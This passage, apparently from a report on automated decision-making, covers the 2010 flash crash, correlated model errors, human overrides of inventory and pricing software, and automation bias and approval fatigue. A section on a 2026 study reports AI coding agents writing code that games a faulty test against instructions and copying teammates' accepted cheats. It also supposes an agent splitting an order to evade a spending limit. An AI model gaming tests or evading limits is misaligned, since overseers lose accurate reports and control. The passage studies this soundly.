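By 14:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to passages of the report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold over 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase theirs had bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders bought some of the difference but wanted to sell it quickly. In the 14 seconds from 14:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to a further quotation in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade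 on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Their programs seem to have followed the same pattern as on the three days before.

Other traders spread the fall to the share market by buying futures and selling shares when the futures became cheap compared with the shares in the index. This trade usually keeps the two prices in line. Between 14:41 and 14:44, both prices fell by about 3%.

At 14:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, more buyers came forward, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Like a kill switch, the pause did not require anyone to diagnose the problem first, but it stopped every trader in that market at once. This is a single case, and the price might have turned at that moment anyway. The pause also did nothing directly for individual shares, which had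 a separate shortage of buyers.

Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the CFTC, concluded that the 2010 flash crash had no single culprit. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes the large sale as a shock to a market already short of buyers, and arbitrage as the way the shock spread. No rule required most of these traders to sell, unlike in the forced-selling spirals in crypto markets. Chilton had already called for more standardised "deep breath mechanisms", short halts when a price moves too violently.

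### When many firms rely on the same model

Automated systems can also fail together without reacting to each other, by making the same mistake. These shared errors add up across companies, whereas independent errors would partly cancel out.

Suppose 100 lenders each use a model to judge borrowers, and each lender's yearly result differs from its forecast by a standard deviation of £1 million. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two lenders, the variance of the total is

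100 × 1² + 100 × 99 × ρ × 1².

| Correlation between lenders' errors | Standard deviation for one lender | Standard deviation for all 100 together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1 million | £10 million |
| 0.1 | £1 million | £33 million |
| 0.5 | £1 million | £71 million |
| 1 (all use the same model on similar borrowers) | £1 million | £100 million |

An auditor who examines one lender sees the same £1 million in every row. If switching to a shared model cut each lender's standard deviation to £0.5 million but raised the correlation between lenders from 0 to 0.5, every lender would be safer by its own measure, while the standard deviation for all of them together would rise from £10 million to about £36 million.

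Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents' errors to be more correlated than human errors, because companies can copy the same agent within and across firms. The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* says a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge credit risks at once. It adds that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions.

Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent this. An expert group that the Bank of England set up with the FCA noted that models from different suppliers can be similar enough to make correlated errors (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2025). The group listed dependence on a few critical suppliers as a separate danger. If one goes offline, many firms could lose a service at once, even if every model is accurate. The group's June 2026 minutes show that members were examining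 how speed and shared technology could create common points of failure.

So far, these warnings are about what could happen. In April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms did not appear to be using generative AI or AI agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". By July, the Bank had reported a significant increase in related risks from cyber and operational weaknesses, because the latest models are better at exploiting software flaws, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. Firms that use the same software are exposed to the same flaws.

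The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has been monitoring AI adoption and the weaknesses that come with it. Breeden reports that the Board made sound practices for financial firms' use of AI a priority for 2026. These practices could improve individual models, but would reduce the correlation only if they also led firms to use different models.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

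AI agents that work as a team can learn to cheat from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round of work. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code just to pass them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the test or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and gave the expected answer.

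Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, which marked each program as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase seems to come from a single sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

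Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. The share who cheated fell from 96% to 68% when they read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Some of them might have done so without the example, given how many cheated after only reading how acceptance worked.

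In larger networks, Vaid connected 256 agents so that each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. No labels marked any work as accepted. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

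Warnings worked much better before the system had approved a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before any work is accepted. Both changes apply to the shared record, so they protect every agent that reads it.

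Agents did not always keep cheating. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That is encouraging, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with an impossible test. It is unknown whether purchasing agents would copy each other in the same way. Suppose one of them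 got around a £10,000 limit by splitting an £18,000 order in two, and the ordering system marked both halves as approved. Other agents that read the purchase history would then have an accepted example to follow.

### Supervising the network as a whole

A safety test of GPT-5.6 Luna on its own would have found the 7% and missed the 94%. Checks on single companies have the same gap. The importer in the kettle chain can show that every order followed its policy, and the high-frequency traders in 2010 could show that they had hardly any position left. Other companies hold the information that would reveal the problem, or it appears only when someone combines several companies' records.

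Some networks have an operator placed to watch the whole system. An exchange sees every trade and can pause them all, and a regional coordinator such as MISO is supposed to watch the whole grid. A supply chain usually has no such operator. Its members could share sales data or train a common model, but they would have to reveal figures that customers and suppliers can use against them in the next price negotiation. A shop that shared its sales data might also see most of the savings go to companies nearer the factory, where orders swing the most.

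Financial regulators can demand information from many firms at once, and the Bank of England is trying to use this power. According to Breeden, the Bank is developing AI scenarios to inform its stress tests, including system-wide exercises. Those exercises can reveal whether firms all plan to sell the same assets to the same buyers, which a test of one bank would miss. The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI agents that trade with each other, to find out when they start to herd. One possible remedy is to build public goals, such as stable markets, into the agents' own goals, but this would be hard to enforce if agents without them earned their owners more money.

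Since late 2024, the UK has had a stronger power to oversee shared suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then directly oversee the services it provides to financial firms. That matters because most firms currently rely on assurances from the suppliers of their AI systems. By April 2026, the Treasury had not designated any companies. Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the Treasury, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A Treasury minister replied that the government expected to make its first decisions that year, but would not name the companies under consideration.

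## Where people can intervene, and whether it helps

Few networks have anyone in charge of the whole, but each firm decides where its own staff can step in. They can do so at five main points:

| Point of intervention | In the kettle warehouse | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | A manager decides that a missed sale costs 19 times as much as a leftover kettle, not 4 times | Every future order |
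| Correcting the inputs | A planner raises the demand forecast because of a promotion | Every order based on that forecast |
| Approving or changing the output | The planner cuts an order from 400 to 250 | One order |
| Handling exceptions | The software holds any order above £10,000 until the planner has looked at it | The orders that meet the test |
| Auditing afterwards | A manager compares 50 of last month's orders with what actually sold | Nothing that has shipped, but perhaps the rules |

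Correcting an input can be safer than changing an output. The larger retailer's software sets a target of 950 kettles, subtracts the 550 in stock or on the way, and orders 400. If a merchant raises the sales forecast from 100 a day to 120, the target rises to 1,130 and the order to 580. The software still subtracts the existing stock and accounts for the cost of unsold kettles. A merchant who enters a bigger order directly has to do both unaided, and may forget the 250 kettles on a lorry.

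### Overriding the decision

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a US car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* explains that the merchants who choose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations, and that the company wanted to know whether they did so out of pride or because they had information the software lacked.

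For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the other 85%. The trial lasted 12 months and involved over 30,000 products, though the main analysis uses the 4,397 that the software flagged in at least 30 stores.

Keeping a slow-selling product in stock can be worthwhile, but it is hard to predict whether it will sell often enough. Suppose a part costs £40 and sells for £70, and a year of storage costs 25% of the purchase price, the rate this retailer used. Keeping one on the shelf then costs £10 a year and selling it earns £30, so the part is worth stocking if it sells more than once every three years.

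The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. For parts in their growth stage (new to the market), the overrides raised it by more than 23%. But most of the parts were older, so the losses on them outweighed the gains.

New parts have no sales history for software to learn from, but merchants can ask manufacturers about demand. During a car's warranty period, dealerships handle most repairs and buy parts directly from the manufacturers, who therefore see early demand that the retailer's data don't contain. Merchants told the researchers that they often talk to manufacturers about this demand.

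The evidence is stronger for the difference between new and old products than for the average loss. In several robustness checks, the average loss is significant only at the 10% level, while the differences between life-cycle stages are significant at the 1% level. The experiment also tested only one kind of override, keeping a product that the software would have removed, so it didn't measure how well merchants manage bestsellers.

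Another study of a car-parts retailer found similarly mixed results. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers overrode 48% of stocking recommendations in one product category. About four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In a further 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation that they could possibly have improved. Their judgement was more useful for new products and for products with volatile demand.

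Some of the bad overrides came from pressure rather than poor forecasting. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones. Managers reported that the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy. When managers overrode a recommendation, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left out products that would have sold. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the software's objectives may have matched the retailer's better than the managers' did.

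### Correcting the forecast

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested human intervention one step earlier, at the demand forecast. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the forecast for some products, and the inventory software then based its decisions on the changed forecast. For other products, the software used its own forecast. The merchants' adjustments raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone.

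The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by their gross margin in the previous year and found that the top tenth accounted for 66% of the net benefit and the top fifth for 97%. Automation alone did better in three of the five lowest tenths, although the evidence for one of these is weak.

Merchants spread their effort widely instead of focusing on the products where it helped. Among established products, they changed the forecast for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. The chain could probably have kept almost all the benefit by having them review only a fifth of its products.

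New products gained the most here too. When merchants adjusted the forecasts, the average squared forecast error fell by about 60% for growth-stage products but barely changed for established ones. However, growth-stage products made up only 3% of the total.

Planners' adjustments to forecasts improved accuracy by about the same amount for products from large and small suppliers, but they raised profits more for products from large suppliers. A firm that judges its planners by accuracy alone could therefore stop them from making profitable changes.

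### What the two experiments show together

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a product | The forecast behind the decision |
| Products | Those the software wanted to remove | A broader range, including products the software wanted to add to stores |
| Average effect of merchants on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where merchants helped most | New products | New products and those with the highest margins |
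| Where merchants did harm | Mature and declining products | Some products with low margins |

The two experiments don't establish that merchants should correct forecasts and leave decisions alone. They differed in their products and in the decisions the software made, and neither tested both kinds of intervention on the same products. Correcting only forecasts might work because the software keeps doing the arithmetic, as in the kettle example. But merchants might also have done well in 2020 if the retailer had asked them only about new parts. To settle the question, a retailer would have to assign products at random to forecast changes, overrides or full automation.

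The case for using human knowledge on new products is stronger because both experiments support it. Merchants in both also intervened far more widely than was useful.

Other research supports involving people early, though not always by letting them edit a forecast. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* reports a laboratory experiment and a field study of a method in which the algorithm learns from human judgement during training. This method was more accurate than either letting people adjust the result afterwards or using their judgement as one more input.

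### Right direction, wrong size

A planner can know something useful and still make the forecast worse. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 kettles, and actual sales are equally likely to be 80 or 120. The squared error is 400 either way. A planner who moves the forecast by 10 in the right direction reduces the squared error to 100, but one who moves it in the wrong direction raises it to 900. These changes reduce the average squared error only if the planner picks the right direction more than 62.5% of the time. For changes of 20, the threshold is 75%.

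More generally, let ε be the software's error and η the planner's change. The variance of the error after the change is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η).

The planner's changes add their own variance, var(η), so they reduce the total only if they cancel enough of the software's errors, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −var(η)/2. The merchants' changes in the 2025 experiment easily met this condition, adding 2,361 to the variance and cancelling 4,130.

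Many planners do less well. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (*Forecast value added in demand planning*, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Reductions usually helped, especially large ones, while increases were more likely to do harm. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. These results may be consistent with the 4.92% gain, because a firm can profit from adjustments that help only half its products if that half earns most of the money.

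*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. The planners usually moved forecasts in the right direction and judged the size of reductions well, but they misjudged the size of increases. The kettle planner who raises an order from 400 to 500 after talking to marketing is probably right that more kettles will sell, but is guessing how many more.

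One method uses planners for what they do well and otherwise involves them as little as possible. It performed about as well as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%, so its benefit is more in saving labour than in improving forecasts.

Planners also count the same information twice. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study of 30 million forecasts at a European grocery retailer, where planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved only half of those. They tended to overcompensate for weather or discounts that the system had already included. If the kettle software has data on the promotion, the planner's extra 100 may come on top of an increase already in the forecast.

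Asking people a different question might prevent this. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking them how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for things the algorithm doesn't know, instead of asking for a complete forecast. Using mathematical models, the researchers prove that random human error does less damage to the result when people are asked for this adjustment.

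*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked, which raised their errors by 20–61%. Showing participants which data the algorithm used reduced the errors by 25%. A line on a planner's screen could help in the same way by confirming that the forecast includes a promotion.

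### When overrides reveal a missing goal

Store managers sometimes change orders because the software is designed to solve the wrong problem. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations at five branches of a supermarket chain. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

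These changes bring stock in earlier than necessary, so they look like mistakes under the system's goal. That goal left out the cost of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves. A box of 24 tins that arrives on a quiet Tuesday may be cheaper to handle than one that arrives on a crowded Saturday, even if it spends four more days in the shop. The managers also seemed to see chances to sell more by keeping shelves better stocked.

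The researchers then built a rule that adjusted the orders automatically, based on the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had and held stock for about as long. Once the chain has identified the missing cost, it no longer needs a manager to correct each order. But it could identify that cost only because managers had been free to change the system's orders, and someone will still have to notice the next missing cost.

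### Blocking only the bad overrides

A firm can also try to predict which overrides will fail. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers.

Zalando's managers can intervene at several points. The company sets a revenue target, and an algorithm looks for the discounts that maximise profit while meeting it. Hard limits cap how far a price may move from week to week. Category managers, who are fashion specialists, can then lower individual prices further. Other managers approve these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only the overall level of discounts, not individual prices.

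In the first experiment, the researchers ranked the proposed price changes by comparing the profit margin that Zalando's software predicted at the human price with the margin it predicted at its own price. They then blocked some of the worst-ranked half at random for 15 days. Blocking the changes raised prices by about 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is less impressive than it sounds because it is a percentage of a small initial profit. In one half of the sample, the human prices would have led to a loss.

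A second experiment, with 650,000 products over 13 days, blocked human price changes regardless of quality:

| Products | Effect of blocking on revenue | Effect of blocking on profit |
|---|---|---|
| All products, most of which had no human price change | −4%, not statistically clear | −4%, not statistically clear |
| Products with a human price change | −38% | −13%, not statistically clear |
| Worse half of those changes, as predicted | −21% | +11%, not statistically clear |
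| Better half of those changes, as predicted | −51% | −32% |

If Zalando had run only the first experiment, it might have banned overrides altogether. The second experiment shows that a ban would have blocked valuable decisions as well as bad ones.

Many of the bad decisions probably came from the managers' habit of setting one discount for every country, which saves time but ignores local demand. Huelden and colleagues think the good decisions worked partly because managers could exceed the algorithm's hard limits. If the software predicts that a 50% discount would be best but is not allowed to change the price that much in a week, a manager contributes the authority to make that change, as well as knowledge.

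Both trials were short. Category managers often cut prices because they expect to be left with too much stock, and the cost of unsold coats at the end of winter doesn't show up in a two-week test. The trials may therefore understate the value of some of the discounts they blocked.

### Amazon takes hands off the wheel

Amazon went further and discouraged overrides in general. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by journalist Alex Kantrowitz, dates the effort to 2012. At the time, employees called vendor managers decided how much of each product to buy and where to store it. Standard forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million. Its scientists tested new formulas by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what the vendor managers had ordered.

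When the predictions were good enough, Amazon added them to the vendor managers' software as advice. In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and senior managers set high targets for the share of decisions that staff should leave entirely to the system.

At first, a vendor manager at Amazon could easily raise an order if a brand announced a big advertising campaign. Later, anyone who overrode the system had to justify it, according to former and current employees quoted in *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. Some changes needed a senior manager's approval. Staff were still formally allowed to intervene, but doing so became risky for them. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, nevertheless called the automated approach "a better model". Amazon says the aim is to free people to build new products, not to eliminate jobs.

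The company's published inventory trials compare one system with another, so they can't show how much the vendor managers' overrides helped. In the case of the advertising campaign, the evidence from car parts suggests a person might have helped, at least for a new or very profitable product.

Amazon used a similar approach in its warehouses. In spring 2019, it told managers at one site to rely on AutoFlow, a program that recommended where to put workers and updated its advice every 15 minutes. BloombergQuint quotes Shobe, who ran the shipping department, as saying the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that the developers could learn from it. Shobe believed his team would have done better than the software.

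Amazon warehouse managers were still resisting staffing software in 2026. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* relays a Business Insider report on internal documents about the software. Managers complained that it took workers away after brief dips in parcel numbers and couldn't tell a strong worker from a frail one. The documents set a goal of much stricter enforcement in 2026. Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites and that managers still made the final decisions. In *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, an engineer's profile on the company's website, Kamnani still gives fully autonomous "hands-off-the-wheel" planning as the aim for its North American sorting centres.

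The documents also contain a serious argument that overrides should be limited because Amazon can't measure an algorithm's accuracy unless the algorithm is in control. If a manager cancels every staff transfer that looks wrong, nobody finds out which ones would have worked. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* suggests that constant overriding made the system harder to improve.

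But a company can solve this problem without banning overrides. The car-parts retailer ignored its merchants' overrides in 15% of stores, which was enough to compare results with and without them. Amazon could do the same with a random share of staffing decisions. Banning overrides creates the opposite gap in the data, because the company can no longer learn what its managers would have got right.

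### What average profits leave out

For mature products with a long sales history, the experiments support letting the software decide without routine changes by staff, but not removing people altogether. In every experiment, staff still oversaw other stores, products or prices while the researchers tested what happened without their changes, so someone would have been there to notice if the software had begun placing nonsensical orders.

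The trials were also too short to measure rare failures. Suppose planners' overrides cost a firm £300,000 a year in ordinary times, but planners would prevent half of the £10 million system failures that otherwise happen about once every ten years. On average, they would save £500,000 a year, more than their overrides cost, so they would be worth keeping. But a one-year trial has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure, so it would probably show that the firm gains £300,000 a year by removing the planners.

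The conclusion depends on how often people would prevent the failure. If planners caught only one in five failures, they would save £200,000 a year on average, and the firm would be right to remove them. None of the override experiments measured this rate. Knight Capital's staff watched the losses grow for so long that it would be a mistake to assume the rate is high.

Limits on an algorithm's output can prevent some rare failures without human intervention. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A minimum and a maximum price would have stopped both. But the firm has to think of the limit beforehand, and as at Zalando, a limit tight enough to block errors will also block some good decisions.

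Amazon has put some checks back. Fortune (2026) reports that after outages on Amazon's retail site, an executive acknowledged that best practices for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping system. These were software changes rather than stock orders, but the same reasoning applies to both. A delay that would waste money on a routine decision may be worthwhile when a mistake could shut down the shop.

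A firm could follow that reasoning by letting software reorder established products, asking merchants about new and high-margin ones, and giving someone the power to stop the whole system. That person might watch the software work correctly for years before having to recognise that it needs to be stopped.

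## Why human supervision weakens

Alibaba's software regularly decides what to order for more than a million product-warehouse pairs. Suppose each pair needs one decision a week and a person needs one minute to check it. Checking a million decisions would take about 16,700 hours a week, the work of about 417 full-time people. If the software flags the most unusual 1% of orders and people check only those, about four people are enough, but the software then determines which orders they see. If 1,000 of the million orders are badly wrong and the software flags 800 of them, the other 200 go out unchecked, however careful the reviewers are.

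In one minute, a reviewer can only notice that an order looks odd. Looking up the promotion, the supplier's record and last year's sales might take ten minutes, and reviewing the flagged 1% would then require about 42 people.

Flagging more orders doesn't necessarily help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on AI agents that ask permission before risky actions, argues that every request tires the reviewer, so a policy that asks more often can be less safe. Suppose a firm raises the share of flagged orders from 1% to 5% without hiring anyone, and its reviewers become half as likely to spot a bad order:

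| Share of orders flagged | Bad orders among them | Share of those that reviewers catch | Bad orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 60% | 480 |
| 5% | 950 | 30% | 285 |

The reviewers stop 195 fewer bad orders even though they see 150 more of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

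### Decisions that outrun people

Hiring more reviewers doesn't give them more time to act. Knight Capital's faulty router made about 1,500 trades a second, a pace at which only a hard limit or a kill switch can help.

Slower systems also make decisions that people can't check. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the person has no sound basis for judging them. The operators in Yokkaichi who phoned their manager about the AI's unfamiliar valve movements were in this position.

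### Automation bias

Even with enough time, people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI in general. A planner who can accept an order with one click but must justify changing it in writing faces the same temptation. Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

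In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a programming agent in a laboratory. Each person completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a hidden mistake but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

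Participants fixed the hidden mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had found the mistake, so a manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will learn very little. Time was more informative, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

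Programming skill helped people fix the hidden mistakes, but familiarity with AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Firms may do better to choose supervisors for their skill in the work they will oversee than for their experience with AI tools.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds for planners, a single good order could undo the caution that follows a bad one.

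Planners don't always trust software too much, however. The car-parts merchants and Amazon's warehouse managers, who knew the work and had to live with the results, often overruled it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI's work at first, then stopping once it was doing well. Planners could similarly override software too often when it is new and too rarely after years of use.

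### Approval fatigue

The largest test of repeated approvals comes from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless.

To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to screen each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053.

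People caught only six dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify a change that also makes the agent more convenient. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong click had no consequences for them. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side blocked, and a check that blocks too much would look good in this test. Still, these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

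This result affects whether a firm should keep planners to prevent rare failures. In the earlier example, planners' overrides cost a firm £300,000 a year, and a £10 million failure happens about once in ten years. The planners are worth keeping only if they would prevent more than 30% of such failures, so a rate of 13.6% would be too low. A planner who knows the products would probably do better than a paid tester, but a firm that relies on this should measure it.

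*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose, or to exploit automation bias with summaries that look harmless.

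Many users switch off the permission requests that interrupt them. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had set up a rule that let some commands run without a request, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Earlier data suggest that some people who appear to have given up on supervision are supervising differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from the approver's role towards the observer's. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, but the data don't show how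 many serious errors passed without an interruption.

### Bainbridge's argument

An observer who steps in only when necessary needs to know what the system is doing and how to take over. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away both. She was writing mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over from operators who used to adjust the equipment by hand. Her argument runs as follows:

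1. Designers see people as slow and unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operator keeps whatever they couldn't automate, together with the job of watching the rest.
2. People are bad at watching. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working.
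3. An operator who runs a plant by hand always has an up-to-date picture of it in mind. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has only been watching has to take over without it.
4. Manual skill fades without use. A rusty operator may overcorrect and make the process swing, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the corrections.
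5. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember what they use. New staff may never acquire it, since it comes from acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were living off the skills of people who had once run them manually.
6. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

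Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a heater on the kettle-moulding machine is slowly failing. The controller raises the power from 37% to 60% and then to 95% to keep the plastic at 220°C. An operator who watches the temperature sees nothing wrong until full power is no longer enough. Bainbridge therefore wanted the automatic system to report unusual changes in its own behaviour and to fail in an obvious way.

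The 2003 blackout fits the second step almost exactly. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn operators that its alarm system had failed, and they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The blackout is weaker evidence of fading skill, because the operators mainly lacked information. Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance and of experienced and inexperienced operators, but she did not measure how much skill people lose after years of monitoring an automated plant.

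### Does skill really fade?

The best recent measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. From late 2021, the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the day.

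The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But both rates would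 also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 then failed to find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI:

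| Share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

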